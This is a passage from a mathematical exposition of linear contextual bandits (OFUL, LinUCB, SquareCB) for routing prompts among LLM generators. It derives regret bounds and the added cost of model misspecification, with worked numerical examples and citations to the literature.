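where S is an upper limit on the length of θ_k, and the factor K makes the bound hold for all generators together. Geometrically, θ_k lies in a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ for which (θ − θ̂_k)ᵀV_k(θ − θ̂_k) ≤ β_k². In the worked round, A's ellipsoid is an ellipse. It is three times as long in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other as in the direction that changes both equally, because code prompts reveal only the sum.

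Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call their algorithm OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty linear bandit algorithm". It finds the combination of an available option and weights in the ellipsoid that gives the highest predicted reward, and chooses that option. With a finite list of generators, this is the same as choosing the generator with the highest upper bound, so OFUL is LinUCB with a multiplier that the proof supports.

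In the worked round, with σ = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, that multiplier is about 1.3. A's upper bound on plain prompts becomes 1.38, above the true value of 0.95. But on the code prompt both upper bounds exceed 1, the highest score the judge can give, so the learner will explore for a long time. Li and colleagues' formula gives about 2.4 for the same δ, but they warn that this may be "conservatively large" in some applications and suggest tuning it. Poon and colleagues used 0.675 in their experiments. A tuned multiplier often works better, but the guarantee that follows does not apply to it.

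### From widths to regret

Suppose every interval holds. Let k* be the best generator for prompt x_t and k_t the one the learner chooses. Then

f_{k*}(x_t) ≤ upper bound of k* ≤ upper bound of k_t ≤ f_{k_t}(x_t) + 2w_{k_t}(x_t).

The last step holds because the prediction for k_t is at most one width above the truth, and its upper bound is one width above the prediction. The regret in a round is therefore at most twice the chosen generator's width. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, finds a similar structure in the analysis of many such algorithms, where the only probabilistic part is the claim that the intervals contain the true values.

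It remains to bound the sum of the widths, using a result known as the elliptical potential lemma. When generator k answers prompt x,

new det(V_k) = old det(V_k) × (1 + u_k(x)²).

In the worked round, B's determinant rose from 5 to 11, a factor of 2.2, and u_B² was 1.2. Every choice with a large u_k multiplies the determinant, but the determinant cannot grow very fast. If every φ(x) has length at most 1, as a normalised embedding does, then after n prompts det(V_k) is at most (1 + n/d)^d. Since y ≤ 2 log(1 + y) for any y between 0 and 1, the sum over those n prompts satisfies

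Σ u_k(x)² ≤ 2 log det(V_k) ≤ 2d log(1 + n/d).

*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), an earlier version of the same work, gives the full proof and traces the idea to statistics papers from 1979 and 1982. A variant of OFUL recomputes its optimistic weights only when the determinant has grown by a fixed factor. This happens about log T times, so the variant needs less computation, and its regret bound is nearly as good.

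With K generators, the total of all the u² terms is at most 2Kd log(1 + T/(Kd)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this limit on the sum of squares into a limit on the sum itself, so that

judge regret ≤ 2β √( 2KdT log(1 + T/(Kd)) ),

where β is the largest multiplier, at most σ√( d log(1 + T/d) + 2 log(K/δ) ) + S. The multiplier grows like √d, and the sum of the u terms grows like √(KdT). Their product is of order d√(KT), up to logarithms.

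Poon and colleagues state a regret bound of order √(KdT) for LinUCB with a separate model for each LLM, ignoring a factor for repeated attempts at the same query. Their proof cites the confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues but omits the √d in its multiplier. Including that √d makes the bound d√(KT) again.

### The bound in numbers

In the running example, d√(KT) = 64 × √4,000,000 = 128,000, or 0.13 per round over a million rounds. In Taberner-Miller's test, the average scores of Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, so a learner could meet this bound and still do nearly as badly as one that sends every prompt to Llama when Gemini is best. The loss per round shrinks with time, as with any regret of order √T.

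The constants and logarithms make the regret bound larger. With σ = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 456,000, or 0.46 per round. With σ = 0.5, which is valid for any score between 0 and 1, it gives more than a million, which is more than the learner could lose.

When scores lie between 0 and 1, regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000, but even the simplified d√(KT) is 12,800. The simplified figure falls below T only after d²K = 16,384 rounds, and the full formula with σ = 0.1 only after about 134,000. Before then, the bound is true but would also hold for a learner that makes the worst possible choice every time.

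The learner may still do well, because the bound has to hold for every set of weights within the length limit and for every order of prompts, and most real problems are easier than the hardest of these. Poon and colleagues ran LinUCB with d = 384 and six LLMs on Math-500, using 100 of its 500 mathematics problems for initial training and 400 for the test. DeepSeek-R1 marked each answer true or false by comparing it with the correct one. For 400 rounds, d√(KT) is almost 19,000, but the first LLM that LinUCB chose for each problem was right 86% of the time, compared with 67% for random choice. The best single LLM also scored 86%, so LinUCB had evidently found good models, but the result is no evidence that it had learned which prompts suit which model.

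Someone with only 10,000 prompts to route therefore needs other evidence that the learner works, such as a comparison with always using one generator. Using fewer features also helps. With d = 16, the simplified figure for 10,000 rounds is 3,200, although a linear formula with fewer features may fit the scores less well.

A proof that allows smaller confidence sets can also improve the learner, because the algorithm uses their width. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared their confidence sets with older, larger ones on a two-dimensional problem over 10,000 rounds and reported a roughly tenfold improvement.

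Regret can also be far below order √T. If each suboptimal arm i has a fixed expected reward Δ_i below the best arm's, Krishnamurthy's argument gives regret of order Σ_i (log T)/Δ_i. This bound does not carry over directly to routing, where the gap between generators varies by prompt and may be close to zero on many prompts. But Krishnamurthy also describes how sufficiently diverse contexts can keep regret to a power of log T, because the data then cover every direction in feature space and uncertainty shrinks on all prompts together. With separate weights, each generator would have to receive diverse prompts, and in the worked round A received only code.

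### Separate weights or shared ones

Instead of keeping separate weights for each generator, the learner can use one list of weights for all of them. As Hu and colleagues note, this works badly when the prompt is the only context, so the features must also describe the generator. For example, the learner might describe each generator by three numbers (a constant 1, its price, and whether it is a reasoning model) and multiply each number by each of the 64 prompt features. That gives 192 weights, however many generators there are. A score for one generator then improves the predictions for the others, and a new generator gets useful predictions before it has answered anything.

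With D features in total, OFUL's regret bound is of order D√T. In the running example with four generators, the bound is 192,000 with shared weights, which is worse than the 128,000 with separate weights. With 100 generators, the bound is still 192,000 with shared weights but rises to 640,000 with separate weights. In general, if m numbers describe each generator, sharing has the lower bound once the number of generators, K, exceeds m². This is only a rough guide, because it compares upper bounds rather than actual regret.

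Separate weights can also be written as one list of Kd weights, with features that are zero outside the chosen generator's block. OFUL's bound is then Kd√T = 256,000, twice the earlier figure, because one ellipsoid in 256 dimensions needs a larger multiplier than four ellipsoids in 64 dimensions each.

For shared weights and a finite number of arms, *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves an upper bound on regret of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, for a variant of LinUCB. It also shows that no algorithm can do better than order √(dT). With the long list of 256 weights, √(KdT) is only 16,000, so the d√(KT) of the simpler analysis is not the best possible rate. But at this scale the logarithmic factors cancel the improvement. For δ = 0.05, they multiply the 16,000 by about 95, which again gives more than a million.

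Separate weights suit a small set of very different models, especially when nobody knows which of their properties matter. For a large pool of related generators, such as one model with a hundred different sets of instructions, shared weights are a better fit. Li and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which some weights are shared and others are specific to each arm.

Sharing weights requires a stronger assumption than realizability for each generator separately, because two generators with the same description get the same predicted score on every prompt. If their expected scores on some prompt differ by 0.04, that prediction is off by at least 0.02 for one of them, so ε is at least 0.02 even if a separate linear model would fit each generator perfectly.

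## How much regret does the linear model's error add?

When ε is above zero, the linear model costs the learner in two ways. Even the best linear formula ranks the wrong generator first on some prompts, which loses up to 2ε each time. The learner also has to estimate that formula from scores that do not quite fit it, and this can multiply the error by about √d. If the learner knows ε and widens its confidence bounds to allow for it, its judge regret is at most of order

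d√(KT) + ε√d·T.

The term d√(KT) is the regret from learning from noisy scores, which is present even when ε = 0. Misspecification adds the term ε√d·T, which grows in proportion to the number of prompts. In the running example, this second term is 160,000 points of judge score over a million prompts, or 0.16 per prompt.

### Largest error and average error

The ε of the earlier sections, the largest error of the best linear formula, is the uniform misspecification. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, use an average instead. In the notation for routing, it is

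ε_avg = min over weights θ of √( (1/T) Σ_t max_k ( f_k(x_t) − φ(x_t)·θ_k )² ).

This takes the formula's largest error across the generators for each prompt that arrives, then the root mean square of those errors over prompts. It is never larger than ε, because the weights that define ε keep every term in the sum to at most ε². It can be much smaller, as in the earlier example with rare French requests for code, where it was 0.008 and ε was 0.02.

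The average error can rise if the mix of prompts changes. The derivation below uses the uniform ε because a confidence bound has to hold on every prompt and the learner does not know in advance which prompts have large errors.

### What the best linear formula loses

Suppose someone hands the learner the weights θ_k that define ε, so that it has nothing left to estimate. It sends each prompt to the generator k′ with the highest linear prediction. If k* is the truly best generator, then

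f_{k*}(x) ≤ φ(x)·θ_{k*} + ε ≤ φ(x)·θ_{k′} + ε ≤ f_{k′}(x) + 2ε.

The loss is at most 2ε, and it gets close to that when the formula's prediction is too low for the best generator and too high for another. With ε = 0.02, two generators with expected scores of 0.800 and 0.761 could have predictions of 0.780 and 0.781. Choosing the generator with the higher prediction then loses 0.039.

Over a million prompts, 2εT is 40,000, or 0.04 per prompt. In Taberner-Miller's test, routing could have gained at most 0.031 per prompt, so this guarantee alone does not show that routing is worthwhile.

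### How small errors become a large one

The learner does not have the weights θ_k, and its estimates of them now contain an extra term:

θ̂_k − θ_k = V_k⁻¹N_k − V_k⁻¹θ_k + V_k⁻¹M_k, where M_k = Σ_s m_k(x_s) φ(x_s).

The terms with N_k and θ_k are the noise and the pull towards zero, as before. M_k adds up the linear model's errors on the n_k prompts that generator k has answered. Its effect on the prediction for a new prompt x is

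bias = Σ_s a_s m_k(x_s), where a_s = φ(x)ᵀV_k⁻¹φ(x_s).

The number a_s is the weight of the score on prompt x_s in the prediction for x. These weights can be large and of opposite sign, and then errors of at most ε each can add up to much more than ε.

For example, suppose a prompt has two features, a constant 1 and its length z. Short questions have z = 0, longer questions have z = 0.1, and whole documents have z = 1. Generator A's expected scores on the three are 0.87, 0.83 and 0.85. A linear formula that always predicts 0.85 is never off by more than 0.02. But if A has answered only questions, half of them short and half longer, least squares fits the line 0.87 − 0.4z. That line matches A's expected scores on questions exactly, but it predicts 0.47 for documents, which is 0.38 too low, and fitting it to more questions would not reduce that error.

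The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how bad this can get:

|bias| ≤ √(Σ_s a_s²) × √(Σ_s m_k(x_s)²) ≤ u_k(x) × ε√n_k.

The limit on the errors holds because there are n_k of them, each at most ε in size. The limit on the weights holds because Σ_s φ(x_s)φ(x_s)ᵀ = V_k − I. This gives Σ_s a_s² = φ(x)ᵀV_k⁻¹(V_k − I)V_k⁻¹φ(x), which is at most φ(x)ᵀV_k⁻¹φ(x) = u_k(x)². For A's prediction on documents, the limit is 0.38, which matches the actual error to two decimal places, so a tighter general inequality would need more information than n_k, ε and u_k(x).

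Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues use this bound in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) for reinforcement learning, where each choice also affects which situations come next. They credit it with saving a factor of √d over an earlier analysis. Without that saving, the error term in the running example would be ε·d = 1.28 per prompt, which is more than the learner can lose.

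### Widening the confidence bound

A learner that knows ε can add the limit on the bias to its confidence width:

w_k(x) = (β_k + ε√n_k) · u_k(x).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the linear prediction φ(x)·θ_k is then within w_k(x) of the estimate φ(x)·θ̂_k for every generator, prompt and round. The noise part of the proof does not change, because the noise is still the score minus its expected value. The rest of LinUCB also stays the same.

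These intervals contain the linear prediction, but the expected score f_k(x) may lie up to ε outside them. Adding ε to every upper bound would cover f_k(x), but it would raise all the bounds equally and so wouldn't change which generator is chosen.

The count n_k includes only generator k's own prompts because each generator has its own list of weights, so scores for other generators cannot bias the estimate for k. Zanette and colleagues add ε√t, where t counts all rounds so far, because they have one shared list of weights and every score affects it. If a learner with separate lists used √t, misspecification would add regret of order ε√(Kd)·T, which is 320,000 in the running example instead of 160,000.

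### The regret bound

Let k* be the truly best generator for prompt x_t and k_t the one that the learner chooses. Write U_k for generator k's upper bound. If every interval holds, then

f_{k*}(x_t) ≤ φ(x_t)·θ_{k*} + ε ≤ U_{k*} + ε ≤ U_{k_t} + ε ≤ φ(x_t)·θ_{k_t} + 2w_{k_t}(x_t) + ε ≤ f_{k_t}(x_t) + 2w_{k_t}(x_t) + 2ε.

The loss in one round is therefore at most 2ε plus twice the chosen generator's width. The 2ε term appears because regret compares the learner with the truly best generator, and comparing only linear predictions would omit it.

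The next step is to add up the widths. The part with β_k gives the same sum as in the realizable case. For the part with ε, suppose that generator k answers N_k prompts in total. While it does so, n_k runs from 0 to N_k − 1, and these numbers add up to at most N_k²/2. The squares of the u terms add up to at most 2d log(1 + N_k/d), as before. By Cauchy–Schwarz again,

Σ ε√n_k · u_k(x) ≤ ε · √(N_k²/2) · √( 2d log(1 + N_k/d) ) = εN_k √( d log(1 + N_k/d) ).

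Replacing N_k by T inside the logarithm and summing over generators leaves ΣN_k outside it, which is just T. The number of generators drops out, and

judge regret ≤ 2β√( 2KdT log(1 + T/(Kd)) ) + 2εT√( d log(1 + T/d) ) + 2εT.

Without constants and logarithms, this is d√(KT) + ε√d·T. The separate 2εT term has no √d, so it is at most a constant times the misspecification term ε√d·T and can be dropped.

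Neu and Olkhovskaya (2020), in *Efficient and robust algorithms for adversarial linear contextual bandits*, also keep separate weights for each arm, and the regret that misspecification adds to their bound doesn't depend on K either. Their algorithm chooses at random, favouring arms with better estimates, and its expected regret is at most 5T^{2/3}(Kd log K)^{1/3} + 2ε√d·T. The weights may change from round to round, but the contexts must be independent draws from one distribution, and the learner must know how their features vary together.

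Zanette and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors, for a single shared list of weights. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* uses a different algorithm to get a bound of the same form when each context depends on the one before.

### The bound with its constants

With σ = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the regret from learning in the running example was about 456,000. The full formula adds 994,000 for misspecification and 40,000 for the comparison with the truly best generator. The total is almost 1.5 million, which exceeds the learner's maximum possible loss of one million. A longer run does not help, because the misspecification term is already 0.99 per prompt and its logarithmic factor increases that figure as the run continues. With ε = 0.005, the total would be about 715,000.

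Neu and Olkhovskaya's bound is lower here, at 354,000 + 320,000 = 674,000, as long as the features vary enough in every direction. It still allows an average loss of 0.67 per prompt. For a service of this size, the formulas are more useful for showing how regret depends on ε, d and T than for predicting the learner's loss.

Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, object to the logarithm in the misspecification term because it eventually makes the regret bound larger than T. They stop its growth by raising the ridge penalty from 1 to 1 + ε²T, which in long runs replaces a logarithm of T with one of 1/ε². In the running example, the penalty rises to 401 and the logarithm falls from 9.7 to 3.7. But the stronger penalty also pulls the estimates further towards zero, so the confidence width has to grow to cover the added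 bias. At a million prompts, this raises the bound by more than the smaller logarithm lowers it.

### When misspecification becomes the larger cost

The two costs are equal when d√(KT) = ε√d·T, which gives

T = dK/ε².

In the running example, this is 64 × 4 / 0.0004 = 640,000 prompts. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Prompts | Learning cost, d√(KT) | Misspecification cost, ε√d·T | Learning cost per prompt | Misspecification cost per prompt |
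|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,500 | 16,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 640,000 | 102,400 | 102,400 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 128,000 | 160,000 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 10,000,000 | 404,800 | 1,600,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The regret per prompt from learning keeps falling because u_k(x) shrinks as scores accumulate. On a typical prompt, u_k(x) is about √(d/n_k), so the part of the width that covers noise, β_k·u_k(x), shrinks towards zero. The part that covers misspecification, ε√n_k·u_k(x), stays at about ε√d because the √n_k cancels. For a generator with 250,000 scores, the noise part is about 0.05 and the misspecification part is about 0.16. With ten times as many scores, the noise part falls to about 0.02 and the misspecification part stays at about 0.16.

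The linear model's errors, unlike noise, do not average out. In the example with documents, a million more questions would give the learner more precise estimates of A's scores on them (0.87 and 0.83) and make it more certain of the wrong line.

The factor √d is less obvious. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) points out that it does not appear in ordinary prediction, where new prompts resemble the ones used for fitting and the average squared error is of order d/n + ε². A bandit learner needs to predict a generator's scores on prompts unlike those it has been sending that generator, and the fit may be much worse there. Zanette and colleagues explain why the error grows by a factor of at most √d on average. A prediction can be far off only on prompts that differ from the generator's earlier ones, and sending the generator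 such a prompt reveals the right score and reduces the error in that direction.

The crossover is proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε to 0.01 moves it from 640,000 prompts to 2.56 million. In the earlier example of a judge whose scores hit the top of the scale, ε was 0.075, which would put the crossover at about 45,500 prompts. But the regret from misspecification would be 0.6 per prompt, making the guarantee nearly worthless at any horizon. Once ε reaches 1/√d, which is 0.125 for 64 features, this regret equals the full range of the scores.

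Using fewer features can lower ε√d even if it raises ε. Going from 64 features to 16 halves √d, so it lowers the regret from misspecification as long as ε less than doubles. It also cuts the regret from learning by a factor of four. With 64 features, ε would have to be below about 0.004 to bring ε√d below the 0.031 that routing could gain in Taberner-Miller's test.

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) shows the same contrast between linear and non-linear rewards in experiments comparing LinUCB with bandits that use an LLM to help choose. LinUCB learned fastest when the reward was a linear function of numerical features. When the reward was strongly non-linear, LinUCB's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the regret of the LLM-based methods grew more slowly.

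Drift in the judge's standards can have the same effect as misspecification. If the weights θ drift, no fixed list of weights fits all the scores, and the distance from the best fixed list acts as ε. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) analyses a learner with shared weights that restarts at intervals. Over a block of n rounds, drift adds at most about ε·n·√d to its regret, up to logarithmic factors. Shorter blocks contain less drift, but the learner has to relearn the weights more often.

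### Why LinUCB's usual width can fail

Suppose the learner ignores misspecification and uses the usual width, β_k·u_k(x). Generator A has answered 100,000 questions, as in the example with documents. Generator B has an expected score of 0.60 on every prompt, so A has rightly received nearly all of the questions. Then documents start to arrive, on which A's expected score is 0.85 but its predicted score is 0.47. With σ = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.09, so A's upper bound is 0.56, below B's 0.60. Once the learner has a good estimate of B, it sends every document to B and loses 0.25 each time. It never corrects its estimate for A because it never gets a score for A on a document.

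The wider bound prevents this by adding 0.38, which raises A's upper bound to 0.94, so the algorithm tries A. After about 280 documents, A's predicted score has risen to 0.66, which is halfway to the true value and already above B's.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) credits the 2017 paper *Misspecified Linear Bandits* with finding that LinUCB is not robust when misspecification is large. Lattimore and colleagues show in the supplement to their paper that LinUCB can fail even when misspecification is small.

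Their example has one shared list of two weights, with true values 1/2 and −1/2, and no noise. For the first half of the run, the learner has only one option in each round, (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even ones. The linear rewards would be ε/2 and −ε/2, but misspecification of size ε changes them to −ε/2 and ε/2. The estimated weights therefore approach −1/2 and 1/2, the reverse of the true values. In the second half, the learner chooses between (2, 1), worth 1/2, and (0, 0), worth 0. It predicts about −1/2 for (2, 1). In a long enough run, the usual width is too small to make up the difference, so the learner picks (0, 0) every time. Both features of that option are zero, so choosing it gives the learner no information about the weights.

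The regret is 1/2 in each of T/2 rounds, for a total of T/4. (Lattimore and colleagues give T/2 because of an arithmetic slip that does not affect their conclusion.) A smaller ε delays the failure but does not reduce the loss per round once it happens. So with the usual width, even a very small ε does not guarantee a small average loss over every horizon.

Lattimore and colleagues correct LinUCB by adding to each upper bound

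ε Σ_s |φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x_s)|,

which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights |a_s|. This is the largest bias that errors of size ε could cause, given the prompts so far. In their example it approaches 3, so the learner tries (2, 1) and finds out what it is worth. They prove regret of order d√T log T + εT√(d log T) for shared weights. With separate weights, the sum runs over generator k's own prompts and uses V_k.

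This correction is never larger than ε√n_k·u_k(x), and it can be much smaller. Suppose there are 64 equally common kinds of prompt, and each of the 64 features is 1 for one kind and 0 for the others. Scores on one kind then don't affect predictions for another. If a generator has answered every kind equally often, Lattimore and colleagues' correction is about 0.02, while the simpler one is about 0.16.

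The choice of correction affects which generator the learner picks. Suppose two generators are each better by 0.1 on half of these 64 kinds of prompt. With the simpler correction, a generator gets a larger width on the kinds for which the learner uses it less. Even after the noise has averaged out, the learner keeps sending about 24% of prompts to the worse generator and loses about 0.024 per prompt, although all its predictions may be right. With Lattimore and colleagues' correction, both generators' widths settle near 0.02 and cancel, so wrong choices become rare. However, their correction takes more computation, because the learner has to go through a generator's whole record for each new prompt, while the simpler one needs only V_k and a count.

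LinUCB can still work when its confidence width is too small. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the linear model is correct. If the options form a smoothly curved set, such as a ball, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T for any fixed positive width, because small changes in the estimates keep changing which option is chosen, which produces varied data. In a simulation on a ball, a quarter of the standard width gave about 40% less regret than the full width, even though the confidence set missed the true weights in about three quarters of rounds.

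When the set of options has corners, the learner may never choose the best one. For a diamond-shaped set, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that a narrow width makes the learner miss the best option for the whole run with probability more than 0.49, in which case it loses at least 0.25 per round. A router chooses from a short list of generators, so the result for curved sets does not apply to it.

Zanette and colleagues expect unmodified LinUCB to do well on "less pathological problems" than those in which the pattern of errors works against the learner. That is plausible for a service whose prompts stay much the same, because each generator then keeps receiving the kinds of prompt on which the learner must evaluate it. But the added regret in the example with documents requires no adversary, only errors of 0.02 and customers who begin to send a new kind of prompt.

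## Can a better algorithm avoid that cost?

An algorithm can reduce the loss from misspecification but cannot eliminate it. When there are very many options, every algorithm loses on the order of ε√d per round on some problems, up to logarithmic factors. With only a few generators, the SquareCB algorithm guarantees a loss of order ε√K per round instead. In the running example, this lowers the misspecification loss from 160,000 to 40,000.

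### How small errors can hide the best option

Lattimore and colleagues start with a simpler problem than routing, with a fixed list of options, no prompts and no noise. Each option has d features, and a single set of weights predicts every option's reward to within ε. They adapt a 2019 construction by Du and colleagues in which the linear model is nearly right but does not help the learner find the best option.

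The construction relies on the fact that the number of vectors that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions grows exponentially with d, even though at most d can be exactly perpendicular. Two vectors of length 1 are nearly perpendicular if their dot product, a·a′, is close to zero.

Suppose one option is worth δ, the others are worth 0, and each option's feature vector is one of these nearly perpendicular vectors. Let the weights be δ times the good option's feature vector. The linear prediction is then exactly δ for the good option, and for any other option it is δ times the small inner product of that option's feature vector with the good option's. If every such inner product is at most ε/δ in size, every prediction is within ε of the truth.

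The same argument works for any option on the list, so the linear model does not narrow down which one is good. When the learner tries a wrong option, it gets a reward of 0, which rules out that option and reveals nothing about the rest. On average, it has to try about half the list. For a long enough list, any method that is sure to find an option within δ of the best therefore needs at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)² )

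queries on some problems. To get within 2ε of the best, this is about 79,000 queries with 384 features and about 13 billion with 768. With the 64 features of the running example, the formula gives only about four, so the exponential growth matters mainly for longer embeddings. It also disappears if the learner accepts a larger error. With 384 features and a tolerance of 20ε, which is about ε√d, the formula gives less than one query.

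### Choosing what to measure

Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for tolerances of order ε√d, a learner needs at most 4d log log d + 16 queries to find an option within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best, however long the list is. With 64 features and ε = 0.02, the learner needs at most about 380 queries, but the chosen option is only guaranteed to be within about 0.49 of the best.

The learner has to choose those queries carefully. An experimental design assigns each option a a share ρ(a) of the queries. Let G = Σ ρ(a) aaᵀ, which is the matrix V_k from LinUCB without its ridge term and divided by the number of queries. If the learner fits the weights by least squares, misspecification changes the prediction for an option b by at most

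ε √( bᵀG⁻¹b ).

This follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the wider confidence bound for LinUCB. An optimal design minimizes the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b over all options b. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is exactly d, so the bias is at most ε√d. Such a design may need about d²/2 options. Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly worse design, whose largest value is at most 2d, because it needs only about 4d log log d options.

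The earlier example with documents shows how much the design matters. Generator A answered equal numbers of short questions (z = 0) and longer questions (z = 0.1), and the fitted line was wrong by 0.38 on documents (z = 1). For that design, the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b is 362. The optimal design, half short questions and half documents, lowers it to 2, the number of features. The fitted line is then 0.87 − 0.02z, and its largest error is 0.038, on the longer questions.

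To control regret when rewards are noisy, Lattimore and colleagues use an algorithm called phased elimination. It starts with every option on the list and a budget of m queries, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a near-optimal design for the options still on the list.
2. Try each option in proportion to its share of the design, for about m queries in total.
3. Fit the weights by least squares, using only the scores from this phase.
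4. Remove every option whose predicted reward is below the highest prediction by more than 2√( (4d/m) log(1/α) ), where α is a small failure probability and the noise has σ = 1.
5. Double m.

For K options, its regret is at most of order

√(dT log(KT)) + ε√d·T log T.

The learning term is smaller than OFUL's d√T unless the list of options is extremely long. The algorithm fixes each phase's queries before collecting any of that phase's scores, so its confidence bounds don't need the extra √d that allows for choices based on earlier noise. The misspecification term has a log T factor because each of the roughly log T phases may remove the best remaining option and keep one that is worse by order ε√d, and these losses can add up. If ε is known, the algorithm can avoid the log T factor by removing options more cautiously.

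Phased elimination does not carry over directly to routing, because users decide which prompts arrive and the router cannot request more documents to complete a design. If contexts are drawn at random and the learner knows ε, *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) achieves regret of order d√(T log T) + ε√d·T, so εT is still multiplied by √d.

### One option that breaks the pattern

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan prove a different impossibility result in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*. If an algorithm's regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, on every exactly linear problem, then its regret grows in proportion to T on some problem where only one option deviates from the linear model.

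The proof starts from an exactly linear problem with about √T options. To meet the regret guarantee, the algorithm must rarely choose inferior options. Over a million rounds with 1,000 options, for example, the guarantee might allow 5,000 inferior choices, so at least one inferior option gets only about five tries on average. If that option's reward were raised until it was the best, the algorithm would behave exactly as before until it tried the option, and a handful of noisy rewards might not reveal the change. The algorithm would then choose other options in nearly every round, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

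This theorem does not apply to a short list of options. An ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores the features and averages each option's rewards separately has regret of order √(NT) with N options, whether or not the rewards are linear in the features. With d features and N at most d², this regret is at most of order d√T, so the algorithm matches the rate for linear rewards and still avoids regret proportional to T when the rewards are not linear. With 64 features, these two goals can conflict only when there are more than about 4,000 options. Since the theorem's construction uses about √T options, it also needs more than about 17 million rounds.

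OFUL, for example, can still fail with only two options. Ghosh and colleagues prove this for options that share one weight and have a single feature, equal to 1 for the first option and 2 for the second. Suppose their expected rewards are −0.5 and −0.3. Both rewards imply a negative weight, and any negative weight makes the option with the smaller feature look better. OFUL therefore settles on the option worth −0.5 and loses 0.2 per round. Separate weights would prevent this failure, because the learner would estimate each reward on its own.

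### Why few generators make a difference

The lower bound that Lattimore and colleagues prove for regret also depends on a long list. With K options, some problem forces every algorithm to have regret of at least

ε × min( T, (K − 1)/2 ) × √( (d − 1)/(8 log K) ).

If the number of options is comparable to the number of rounds, the lower bound matches the upper bound's ε√d·T up to logarithms. With 1,000 options, 64 features and ε = 0.02, the lower bound is only about 11 points of reward over the whole run, regardless of its length. Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) give a version with the same limitation in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) notes that once there are more rounds than options, an ordinary bandit algorithm can match the lower bound up to logarithms.

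That doesn't yet answer the question for a router. The router here has only four generators, but it can't try each one on every possible prompt, so it has to generalise from the prompts it has seen.

Ordinary supervised learning avoids the factor of √d because new prompts resemble the old ones. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study the intermediate case, where the new data differ somewhat from the old. Let C be the largest factor by which any kind of example is more common in the new data than in the old. With unlimited data, the average squared error of least squares on the new data is at most of order Cε². They also construct a case with only two candidate models in which least squares picks the one whose error is as close as desired to Cε², even though the other's error is just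 ε².

Least squares can choose the worse model because it minimises the average squared error regardless of which prompts the errors fall on. For example, a model that is wrong by 0.04 on a quarter of prompts and exactly right on the rest has the same average squared error as one that is wrong by 0.02 everywhere. If the new data come entirely from that quarter, the first model's error is 0.04, twice that of the second.

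This leads to a limit that depends on K instead of d. Suppose a learner first sends each prompt to one of K generators, chosen uniformly at random. Any policy it later follows always sends certain prompts to a given generator, which the random phase chose for those prompts one time in K. So C is at most K, and the typical error grows by a factor of at most √K. With four generators, √K is 2, while √d is 8.

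However, choosing at random forever would lead to very high regret. The learner needs to favor the generators that look best while keeping enough randomness to limit the error.

### SquareCB

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, achieve this with SquareCB. The algorithm predicts scores with an online regression method that updates after every round, then converts the predictions into probabilities using a simple formula from a 1999 paper by Abe and Long. *Beyond UCB* states the algorithm for losses, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) restates it for rewards, which fits judge scores better.

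In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It predicts a score ŷ_k for every generator k. Call the generator with the highest prediction b.
2. It gives every other generator the probability p_k = 1/(K + γ(ŷ_b − ŷ_k)), and gives b the remaining probability.
3. It draws a generator from these probabilities, sends it the prompt, and updates the regression with the judge's score.

This rule is called inverse-gap weighting because a generator's probability falls as its predicted score drops further below the best. The setting γ controls how quickly it falls. With γ = 0, all generators are equally likely, and with a very large γ the learner almost always chooses b. For predictions of 0.82, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.65 and γ = 113, the probabilities are about 76%, 14%, 6% and 4%.

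The regression method must predict almost as well as the best linear model chosen after seeing all the data. Its total squared error may exceed that model's by at most Reg_Sq, for every sequence of prompts, choices and scores. A small variant of ridge regression, which adds the current prompt's features to V_k before predicting, satisfies this condition. With K separate lists of d weights, Reg_Sq is about Kd log(T/(Kd)), or 2,100 in the running example, which is small compared with a million rounds.

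### Why the probabilities work

For a given prompt, let k* be the truly best generator and let e_k = ŷ_k − f_k(x) be the error of each prediction. The expected loss in that round is

( ŷ_b − Σ_k p_kŷ_k ) − ( ŷ_b − ŷ_{k*} ) + ( Σ_k p_ke_k − e_{k*} ).

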